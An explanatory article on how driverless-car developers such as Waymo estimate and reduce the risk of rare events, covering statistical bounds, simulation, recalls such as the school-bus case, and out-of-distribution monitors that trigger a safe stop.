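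Liu and Feng prove that if critical events make up a fraction 10^(−r) of the data, a gradient estimated from all the data has at least 10^r times the variance of one estimated from the critical events alone. If critical events make up a millionth of the data, the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof assumes that the contributions of ordinary driving to the gradient cancel out exactly, and that gradients are typically as large in ordinary data as in critical data. They consider the second assumption roughly true at the start of training. The problem also gets worse as cars get safer, because safer cars produce fewer critical events to learn from.

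They argue that this difficulty does not depend on whether the distribution is long-tailed. That is right for measuring total risk, since the zero-event bound is the same whether the deaths come from a hundred types of situation or a hundred thousand. The shape of the distribution still matters for reducing total risk, because it determines how much risk each fix removes.

Liu and Feng developed dense reinforcement learning to try to get round the curse of rarity in testing. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. Here the program controls the surrounding traffic and learns when a simulated driver should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. It trains only on the critical moments, which greatly reduces the variance. In *Nature* in 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues reported that this made safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That would cut 294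 million miles to between about 3,000 and 300,000. But they measured the speed-up for crashes with the kinds of traffic they had modelled, so it does not transfer directly to deaths from all causes.

### What a simulator leaves out

Importance sampling can make a loose horse a thousand times more common, provided the simulator contains horses. If it does not, the horse's probability is zero in every run, and no weighting can bring it back. The real crash rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

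total rate = rate from modelled situations + rate from missing situations

With faster simulation, engineers learn more about only the first part, the risk from modelled situations. Suppose excellent simulations show that these situations cause one fatal crash per billion miles, and the fleet has also driven 30 million miles on real roads without one. The upper limit on the fatal crash rate from situations missing from the simulator is still one per 10 million miles, a hundred times the simulated rate. More runs of the same simulator would not change the unseen rate, which belongs to this second part.

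A search program can find failures that its makers did not expect. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, use adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision. It might find that several small position errors in a row, each harmless by itself, cause the car to hit a pedestrian. But the search is limited to the scenarios the engineers choose, such as a pedestrian on a crossing or a merge onto a highway, and to their model of the sensor errors. Because the program looks for failures, the share of runs that end in a crash does not estimate the crash rate on the road.

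The modelled part of the evidence depends on the accuracy of the model. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulated road users can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. If the simulated pedestrians always look before they cross, the car may do well in millions of runs and still be unprepared for someone who crosses while reading a phone.

### When old miles lose their value

The zero-event bound assumes that the fleet stays the same. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defends RAND's conclusion and notes that the argument assumes an unchanging system used in an unchanging way. Driverless cars meet neither condition, because developers regularly change the software and move into new areas.

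Suppose a software release stays in service for six weeks, during which Waymo's fleet drives about 24 million miles. If nobody dies, those miles alone show only that the release causes fewer than 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 12 times the human rate. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases in its crash statistics and says dividing them would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it could hide a bad release for some time.

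*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* finds no established method for adjusting failure probabilities measured on an earlier version of the software. One partial remedy is to run the new software on inputs recorded by older vehicles. Engineers can then use the old data to estimate how often the conditions that trigger failures occur, and observe how the new software responds to them. This works less well when the new car would have behaved differently and so changed what happened next.

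The evidence is weaker for new cities. By Waymo's figures, the human benchmark rate for serious-injury crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the same mileage without such a crash is stronger evidence in San Francisco. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without one by the end of June 2026, which it reports as a 100% reduction. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none, so the Atlanta record is encouraging but not conclusive. Waymo also notes that none of the cities in its data gets much snow, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it.

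Most of the system may be unchanged after an update, so discarding all earlier evidence each time would be too strict. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Strigini helped to develop, let an assessor use prior evidence without claiming more than it supports. The assessor makes one limited statement and then assumes the least favourable situation that fits it.

For example, an assessor may be 90% confident, based on the design and the record of earlier versions, that a release has at most a tenth of the human death rate h. The method then assumes that its rate is exactly a tenth of h with 90% probability, and only just above h with the remaining 10%, because a slightly worse release is the hardest kind of bad release to expose. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the release is at least as safe as a human driver is:

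0.9·exp(−0.1·h·n) / [0.9·exp(−0.1·h·n) + 0.1·exp(−h·n)]

At the current human rate, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 81 million miles, instead of the 294 million needed without prior evidence. An assessor who starts with only 50% confidence needs about 321 million miles, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the mileage. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the 90% was justified. It would not be justified after an update that had a one-in-five chance of introducing a serious new fault.

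### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

No single test can show that severe harm is rare, so Waymo combines several kinds of evidence before it approves a release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) required performance criteria for each new software version and each expansion of the operational design domain (ODD). The industry's standards define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), sets out twelve criteria, and Favaro (2026) presents them in a journal article.

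The criteria cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, collision avoidance, predicted collisions, impeded progress, traffic rules, vulnerable road users, high-severity risks, conservative estimates of severity, risk management, and monitoring in the field. Several of them deal with harms too rare to count:

- **Predicted collisions.** Waymo adds simulated outcomes of near misses to the collisions it has observed, and compares the predicted rate at each level of severity with a human benchmark. This yields more data than crashes alone, but the figures for severe harm then depend partly on the simulator.
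- **High-severity risks.** Waymo checks how well its tests cover foreseeable situations with a high potential for injury, and how the car performs in them. It also judges how many such situations may still be unknown, for example from the rate at which new ones turn up.
- **Conservative estimates of severity.** Engineers rate each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. A bug that made a car drift harmlessly across an empty lane would get the rating for a full lane.

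The discovery rate of new high-severity situations is close to what a Good–Turing estimate measures. Favarò and colleagues use it to inform a qualitative judgement. They publish no numerical targets for this or any other criterion, and say that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell what results would lead Waymo to hold back a release, although they can see which criteria it considers.

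Waymo's method of setting priorities may also have a weakness. It gives precedence to high-severity situations that make up more than "X%" of their group, and the paper doesn't give the actual number. If the danger comes from a hundred thousand types of situation that are each extremely rare, almost none would reach such a threshold.

A committee of senior managers reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and a safety board makes the final decision. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, but Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has been enough to block a release. A separate team, also within Waymo, examines whether the process itself is sound.

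The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can keep dense fog out of the ODD, introduce the software in stages, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in cities where the evidence is weaker. A cap limits the harm from a mistaken approval. If a release had ten times the death rate of human drivers, a first stage of 1 million miles would cause about 0.1 deaths on average, while a year at Waymo's current mileage would cause about 21.

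## Finding and fixing rare cases one at a time

Once a release is on the road, the fleet meets situations that its tests left out, and engineers start fixing how the vehicles handle them. ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

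| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at red lights, and tests confirm it | Engineers know that the car sometimes hits thin chains |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a street parade, but nobody has tried it | The car would drive into a hazard that nobody has thought of |

A dangerous scenario becomes known when developers find it and safe once they fix it. Under the standard, developers should shrink both the known-unsafe and unknown-unsafe categories until the remaining risk is acceptable.

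The scenarios left in the unknown and unsafe cell limit what drive-and-fix can achieve, and the grid does not show how many there are. A scenario's cell also depends on the software version, so an update can move a scenario the car handled well last month back into an unsafe cell.

### From one collision to a new release

A chain strung across a driveway is thin, easy to miss and uncommon on public roads. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company's cars hit at least 16 chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. The report only outlines the repair, but a chain can illustrate the steps the industry usually takes.

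Someone or something has to notice the event. A collision is obvious, but most useful events leave subtler signs, such as hard braking, a request for remote assistance or a complaint from a resident. Software filters search the fleet's logs for these signs, and people review the results. A filter misses events that its developers did not think to look for. For example, if a car passes a school bus's stop arm without braking hard or hitting anything, only a filter written for school buses or an outside report would reveal it.

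Engineers then reconstruct the event by replaying the recorded sensor data through the software. The lidar may have picked up a few points from the chain that the perception software discarded as noise, or perception may have reported an object that the planner treated as something the car could drive through. Waymo attributes its collisions to faults both in detecting the barrier and in responding to it, and the two need different repairs.

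A repair tested only on the original recording may work only for that chain on that driveway. So the engineers generate variants in simulation, changing the chain's height, sag and colour, the light, the robotaxi's speed and other features. Eight such features with five values each give 390,625 combinations, too many to examine individually, so the engineers run a sample or search for combinations in which the robotaxi fails. The simulated traffic must also react to the robotaxi. In a plain replay, a vehicle behind the robotaxi keeps its recorded speed and would pass through a robotaxi that now brakes earlier.

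To fix a case, engineers can add labelled examples and retrain a network, change a rule in the planner, mark the gate on the map, or remove the location from the operational design domain (ODD). Marking the map is quick but helps only with gates that someone has already found.

Before release, engineers test the new software on a library of older scenarios to check for regressions, which are things the car used to do well and now does badly. For example, a car made more sensitive to thin objects might brake sharply for a low branch or a loose strip of plastic tape and risk being hit from behind.

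A new release usually goes to part of the fleet first, which catches frequent faults better than rare ones. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, and a tenth of its cars have a new release that mishandles one bus in 1,000. The updated cars will meet about 300 buses in the first week, and there is a 74% chance that the fault will not appear in that time.

Confirming that a rare problem is gone also takes time. The 16 barrier collisions happened at a rate of about eight a year. At constant mileage, Waymo would have needed four and a half months without another one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Waymo claims that the final software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but gives no figure. The last collision on its list happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the update, and the report does not specify which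 version that car was running.

### What a recall records

American law requires a manufacturer to notify the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, of a safety defect and its remedy. This counts as a recall even if the defect is in software and no car goes back to a workshop. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so it can finish the repair long before it notifies NHTSA. For example, it had updated its whole fleet to prevent collisions with chains and gates by 26 December 2024, but decided on a recall more than four months later.

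These filings are the best public record of how individual cases are handled. InsideEVs lists two earlier Waymo recalls from 2024, one involving vehicles under tow and one involving poles. Four later filings include enough dates to trace how those cases were handled.

| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | First event named | Remedy on all affected vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 |
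| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded, faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Interim limits on 20 April 2026 |
| July 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

The first repair in the table took two years and the school-bus repair took eight weeks. Four cases are too few to show a trend, and a chain across a driveway is a less urgent problem than a child in front of a bus. The record is also Waymo's own account, and the company left the form's field for the cause blank in all four cases, although it explained some of the faults elsewhere on the form.

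Flooding shows that a "fix" doesn't always improve the driving. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and went on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood carried the car into Salado Creek and that another empty car had become stranded in floodwater earlier that month.

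The car had recognised the hazard and chosen the wrong response. Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This reduced the fleet's exposure to flooding but did not make any car better at handling water. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

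Flooding disrupted the fleet again that November, when cars got stuck on and around flooded streets, according to a local account relayed in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The recall concerned cars that drove into water on faster roads, so the interim remedy had not necessarily failed. A car that stopped on a flooded city street may have avoided that mistake but blocked the street instead.

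### The school-bus recall

A school bus in the United States flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm while children get on or off. Approaching drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped, because a child may cross the road in front of the bus.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the number of vehicles with the same system at about 2,000. In a later request for information, NHTSA said the car passed the bus's front crossing arm near children getting off, turned left across the front of the bus, and went past the stop arm on its other side.

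The same thing was happening in Austin, Texas, where cameras on the buses recorded passing vehicles. On 20 November, the school district sent Waymo a letter listing 19 violations since the start of the school year. By the district's count, reported by The Washington Times, five came after Waymo had told the district that an update had solved the problem. In one case, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

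Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains one way this happened. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. It had caused no known problems at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes determined that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

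This was a regression in the strict sense. The feature had not changed, but in combination with the new prediction software it turned a correct stop into a dangerous one. A test in which the car waits through a long loading stop might have exposed the problem, provided the new software misjudged the simulated bus in the same way as a real one.

Waymo then went through the repair cycle quickly:

- **22 September 2025.** Field monitoring recorded the first known event. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and continued before the stop arm had folded back.
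- **October.** Engineers looked into a rising rate of such events, found the fault and wrote a change.
- **30 October.** An internal safety committee decided to send out the change ahead of the normal release schedule.
- **5 to 17 November.** After what it describes as successful validation, Waymo updated the fleet in stages.
- **10 December.** Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles.

The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo also made other improvements around school buses but did not describe them. It knew of no collisions and linked the fault to 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November.

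Those 12 citations are fewer than the 19 violations that Austin alone had recorded by then, so at least seven of the district's cases either brought no citation or, in Waymo's view, had some other cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Atlanta school district had been counting violations since May 2025. Any that occurred before the August release could not have come from the fault in the recall. School bus violations that look the same to an observer may therefore have different causes in the software.

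#### After the update

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin between the November update and late January 2026. In one, on 12 January, the car stopped correctly but then drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. The recall remedy could not have prevented this, because it changed how the car ranked its own reasons for moving.

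Waymo also looked for better data. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company met the Austin school district in December to review the collection of data on light patterns and conditions. Koopman cites a later *Wired* article, headlined as saying that the district's attempt to help train the cars didn't work, as an example of retraining that fails to fix a known problem. He suspects, though he labels this as speculation, that end-to-end learning is to blame, because engineers then have to find data that will remove the unwanted behavior. The fault described in the recall suggests a simpler problem, since more footage of flashing lights would do little for a car that had already detected the lights and stopped, but then drove on.

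Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week and that he was confident they did so more safely than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of the 12 January event, reports that five human drivers passed the same bus. But Peña gave no rate per encounter for either group, and a city has far more human drivers than robotaxis.

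#### The federal investigations

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a remedy was adequate. It opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was on every affected car. The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article based on the regulator's filing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

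Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the remedy did not end the problem. What that majority shows about the fix's effect depends on how long NHTSA kept counting. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. If the count then ran for another 50 weeks, an unchanged weekly rate would put about 85% of the incidents after the fix. With invented counts of 12 incidents before the fix and 13 after, the weekly rate would have fallen by 80% over those periods. If all 13 had happened by early March, the fall would be only about 40%. An outsider would need the total count, which is missing, to choose between these two readings.

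Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations can go uncited, as happened with the first event in Waymo's own chronology.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, opened a separate investigation in January 2026. It expected to finish in 12 to 14 months, or early 2027. Neither agency has yet determined why cars kept passing buses after the update.

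### One model for many cases

Instead of making a long series of narrow repairs, developers can build a system that generalises. Many now start from a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text from far outside driving. The training material already covers mattresses, horses and police officers. Developers then train the model further on driving data so that it produces a path for the car, sometimes with a short written explanation of its choice.

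Poutine, a 3-billion-parameter model built by researchers in Montreal, won Waymo's 2025 competition on recordings of rare driving situations, scoring 7.99 out of 10 on a test set held by the organisers. The model proposes a path for the next few seconds of a recorded scene, and its score depends on how close that path is to ones that human raters judged good. This is a fairer test than one designed by the developer, but the recorded scene doesn't respond to the proposed path, and a model can have a good average score even if a few of its paths would have been fatal.

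Nvidia trained its Alpamayo-R1 model, released in late 2025, to reason in words about causes before choosing a path. By the company's own measurement, this made the model's planning up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than that of a version that predicted only the path. Accuracy here means closeness to the path a human driver took. A 12% gain doesn't imply 12% fewer crashes, because a car can stay very close to the human path until the moment when it should have braked.

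Developers can also address rare cases by generating data for them. In February 2026, Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, and showed it producing camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Such a simulator could supply the loose horse that an ordinary simulator lacks, but someone still has to request it, and the generated horse has to move and reflect laser light enough like a real one for the training to carry over to real roads.

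These results make it more plausible that one round of training can cover a family of situations, though none of them shows that a fleet has fewer dangerous surprises on the road. The developer also loses some of the control that explicit rules provide. If a rule ranks one goal above another, an engineer can change the order and check the result. A large network has no such rule to edit, and retraining it to wait for school buses may also change how it behaves behind a stopped delivery van.

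### When a fix holds

A repair helps only if the situation recurs in a form the car can recognise. Cars encounter school buses every school day, so even a narrow repair is very useful. But the buses vary. The two Austin incidents that the NTSB singled out in January 2026 involved buses from different manufacturers, and a car has to recognise the lights and stop arms on both. If an event happens only once in the life of a fleet, a repair may have no practical benefit.

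A repair also has to cover variants of the case it fixes, and the freeway recall of 2026 shows how one can fall short. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off lanes under construction and entered those lanes. The April measures mainly addressed awareness of freeway closures. In May, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

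Waymo restricted freeway driving again and this time changed the software more broadly. The cars got better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority, and slowed down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down is the most useful of these changes against new variants, because a car can do it without confirming that it is in a construction zone. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered such a zone, which suggests that it did not expect the software to catch every case.

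The repair must not break anything else, and that risk grows with the number of parts that depend on the one being changed. The August 2025 release changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do, and those predictions affect nearly every decision the cars make. Testing such a change only in the situations it was meant to improve would miss most of the situations where it could cause harm.

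Finally, engineers have to find and fix rare cases faster than changes in the fleet's surroundings create new ones. Waymo began serving San Antonio in February 2026 and lost a car to a flood there in April. If expansion brings in four new dangerous types of situation a month and the engineers can repair three, the number of unrepaired types grows by one a month, however good each repair is. A company can slow its expansion or hire more engineers, but it has less control over construction crews, who may move cones overnight after engineers have tested against the old layout.

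## Recognising a situation the system was not prepared for

Engineers cannot address every case before a car meets it, so the car sometimes has to rely on its general fallback, and something has to trigger it. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Developers can write specific checks for most of them, such as a dead sensor, a failed power supply or weather outside the operational design domain (ODD). But the list also includes situations "beyond imagination", which no developer can write a specific check for, so the car has to infer them from indirect signs.

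### Four kinds of check

A hardware self-check compares readings from the car's own parts, such as voltages, temperatures and message timing, with allowed ranges. If a camera stops sending images, the check fails and fallback begins. The check is poor at catching a part that runs normally but delivers bad data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples such as blurred camera images, a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate, and a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. In all three cases, the part could pass a simple test of whether it is switched on and responding.

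The software monitors the operational design domain (ODD) by classifying each relevant condition from weather data, the map and the vehicle's sensors, then comparing the result with the permitted values. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out these steps for automated trucks, with snowfall as an example. If only light snow is permitted and the software classifies heavy snow as light, the comparison finds no violation and the truck drives on. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict what the vehicle does while it can still drive safely. ODD monitoring does not help with unexpected events inside the ODD, such as a wardrobe lying on a dry street.

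Disagreement between two measurements of the same thing can also reveal a problem. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of a monitor that compares distances measured by lidar and by a pair of cameras. If one measures 15 metres and the other 40, at least one is wrong. However, the two sensors can agree because both have missed the hazard, as they might with a thin chain across a driveway.

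A mismatch between two models can also be a warning sign. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the internal activity of an object detector with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Their monitor condenses each into a list of 64 numbers, treated as a vector, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the cosine is below 0.843, the monitor flags the image as one in which the detector has probably missed a person.

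An uncertainty estimate measures how reliable the software's predictions are. In *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023), Zhou, Cao and colleagues train several models of how other road users move, each on a different random sample of the same data. Each model scores how well a planned action would turn out, and the lowest score becomes the estimate for that action. In a familiar scene, the models might give scores of 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9, so the estimate is 7.9. In a type of scene that rarely appears in the data, they might give 8, 5 and 1, so the estimate is 1.

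Comparing the outputs of several models fails when they all make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they learned from the same recordings. A single network's confidence score is even less reliable. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that developers cannot use these scores as they stand to detect failures, because a network can be wrong with high confidence.

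### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection estimates whether an input comes from a different population than the training data. This differs from checking whether the input is within the car's operational design domain (ODD), as Hodge and colleagues illustrate with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside the ODD, so an ODD monitor would let it pass, but the network may never have learned it.

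An image-recognition network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a score for each label it knows. Some detection methods measure how far the features are from those of the training images. Others measure how uncertain the network's choice of label is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither quantity measures unfamiliarity. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever features separate the two. If a picture of an aeroplane has some of those features, the network may label it a cat with high confidence.

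In one study, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The features it computed for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. A standard distance method scored 0.537 at telling dogs from the training classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the same study, 14 larger models were tested with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. Methods based on label scores accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

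Li and colleagues found that adding an "anything else" label and training the network on examples of it works only when those examples resemble the surprises that come later. They name driving as a field in which the surprises differ each time. They also tested training the network to give low-confidence predictions on odd images, which cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. In a car, the same training might improve detection of strange objects but make the system worse at recognising a pedestrian in fog.

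These tests used single still images. A car tracks objects over time and usually has several types of sensor, so the error rates do not apply to driving, but the cause of the errors probably does.

### A detector based on prediction errors

A driving system can also test itself against what happens next. It constantly predicts where other vehicles will go, and a few seconds later it can measure how wrong it was. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, turn these errors into an alarm:

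1. At each time step, measure the average distance between a vehicle's predicted and actual positions. Call this error e.
2. Pair each error with the one before it. Errors normally switch between a low level in simple traffic and a high level in complex traffic, and the pairs capture how often they switch.
3. Group the errors into blocks of 50 and calculate how much the pairs in each block differ from those in normal driving. This difference is D.
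4. Update a running score W, which starts at zero: new W = max(0, old W + D − 0.05).
5. Raise the alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

D is a standard statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a formula that rates the similarity of any two pairs, from almost 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones:

D² = average similarity within the block + average similarity within normal driving − 2 × average similarity between the two

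D is small when a block looks like normal driving, because its three terms nearly cancel. Familiar blocks have an average D of 0.05, and this offset is subtracted from each block's D before the result is added to the score. The alarm goes off when the score passes the threshold b. Suppose b is 0.5 and the car enters traffic where D rises to 0.20. Each block then adds 0.15, so the score reaches 0.60 after four blocks and sets off the alarm. A single odd block adds 0.15, which fades as quieter blocks follow.

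Raising b makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Guo and Su prove that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with b, while their upper limit on the average detection delay grows only in proportion to b. Each doubling of the time between false alarms therefore adds roughly the same delay. The proof requires a score that tends to fall in normal driving. The score does not have this tendency if the offset exactly equals the familiar average, so an engineer relying on the guarantee would set the offset a little higher.

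The method was tested on three sets of recorded traffic. The table gives the share of familiar driving that set off the alarm when the threshold was low enough to detect 95% of unfamiliar driving.

| Recorded traffic | Guo and Su's method | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| American highways | 24% | 36% |
| Boston and Singapore | 31% | 43% |
| Beijing | 39% | 51% |

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a detector with no information would score about 95% on this measure. The method is therefore far better than chance and clearly better than its rivals, but no operator could stop a car every time the method raised an alarm.

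The unfamiliar driving was also artificial. Guo and Su shifted recorded paths by up to a metre, and by half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. They kept the shifts small to make the test hard, but it only shows whether the method detects wrong predictions about traffic. Many rare events, such as a flood on an empty road, don't affect those predictions. The method is also slow for a sudden hazard. At ten readings a second, one block lasts five seconds, and a car at 40 mph travels almost 300 feet in that time.

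### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer has a much better detector. Situations that the car cannot handle occur once per 100,000 miles, the detector catches 95% of them, and it raises a false alarm once per 5,000 miles. Over a million miles:

| Outcome | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triggers | 10 × 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Missed situations | 10 × 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Needless triggers | 1,000,000 / 5,000 | 200 |

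Only 9.5 of the 209.5 triggers, or about 4.5%, are correct. A fleet with this detector driving Waymo's 4 million miles a week would have 38 correct triggers, 2 misses and 800 needless triggers in that time. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging a monitor by the safety it adds, the hazards that remain and the availability lost, which correspond to the three rows of the table.

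Limiting false alarms to one every 5,000 miles already requires a very accurate detector. If the detector made one decision per mile, its error rate would have to be 0.02%. Guo and Su's rate of 24% on highways, applied once per mile, would be 1,200 times as high.

Catching more of the dangerous situations would hardly change the proportion of correct alarms. Even if the detector caught all ten, less than 5% of its alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, false alarms would have to fall to one per 105,000 miles. The proportion also falls as engineers fix more of the cases the car can't handle. If unhandled situations came only once per million miles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. In a new city where they came once per 10,000 miles, almost a third would be.

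### When a stop is worth its cost

An alarm that is wrong 95% of the time may still justify a stop, depending on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the car cannot cope with what lies ahead, C the average harm if it continues and cannot cope, and S the average harm of stopping. If the car can cope, continuing does no extra harm, so the expected harm of continuing is p × C. Stopping costs S either way. The car should therefore stop when:

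p × C > S, or equivalently p > S / C

The harm of stopping, S, includes any danger that remains after the stop, since, as Kröger and Brettin stress, a stopped car is not necessarily safe. With p at 4.5%, stopping is better if the harm of continuing is more than 22 times the harm of stopping.

Both harms vary with the place, and the threshold moves with them. The harm figures below are invented, in arbitrary units.

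| Place | C | S | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street with space at the kerb | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Busy city lane | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Freeway lane with no shoulder | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Railway crossing | 100 | 500 | never |

The same 4.5% alarm would stop the car on either city street but not on the freeway or the crossing. The car also has intermediate options, such as slowing down, and the same comparison applies to each.

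Calculating p is harder than the rule implies, because a detector produces a score, and converting that score into a probability requires knowing how common unhandled situations are where the vehicle is driving. A developer who uses the rate from a familiar city will set p too low in a new city where such situations are more common.

The car swept away in San Antonio had detected the floodwater but driven on. Waymo describes this defect only on higher-speed roads. A system designed to heavily penalise stopping in fast traffic would behave this way, although the company has not given that as the reason. The harm from driving on was also high. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that crews recovered the car from beside the creek four days later.

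### When nothing triggers the fallback

The worst case is an unknown event that the system confidently mistakes for a familiar one. For example, a road crew closes a freeway lane with a line of cones, and the software interprets it as an open lane with some cones beside it. The hardware passes its self-checks, and the weather and road type are inside the ODD. Camera and lidar agree on where the cones are. The models all predict a clear path ahead, and the scene resembles thousands of ordinary freeway recordings. The system estimates that p is close to zero when it is actually close to 1, so under the stopping rule the car continues at full speed.

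Something like this happened in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars missed ramp-closure signs. The cause of the later Bay Area incident is less clear. Waymo names both a failure of recognition and misplaced priorities as possible causes, and only a failure of recognition would leave the fallback with nothing to respond to.

Such events can also escape the filters that search the fleet's logs, and then they stay both unknown and unsafe in ISO 21448's grid.

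A 95% catch rate can hide a type of dangerous situation that the detector always misses. The detector may catch 19 types every time and miss the twentieth every time, so that every car in the fleet makes the same mistake whenever it meets that type. The rate also covers only situations that somebody thought to include in the test, and it can't be measured for the others.

### Adding a second monitor

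If a second monitor also missed 5% of unhandled situations, and its misses were unrelated to the first's, only 0.25% would get past both. In the example above, misses would fall from one per 2 million miles to one per 40 million. Needless triggers would roughly double to 400 per million miles, because either monitor could cause one. A developer could avoid that increase by requiring both monitors to agree before the car stops, but the car would then miss nearly 10% of unhandled situations.

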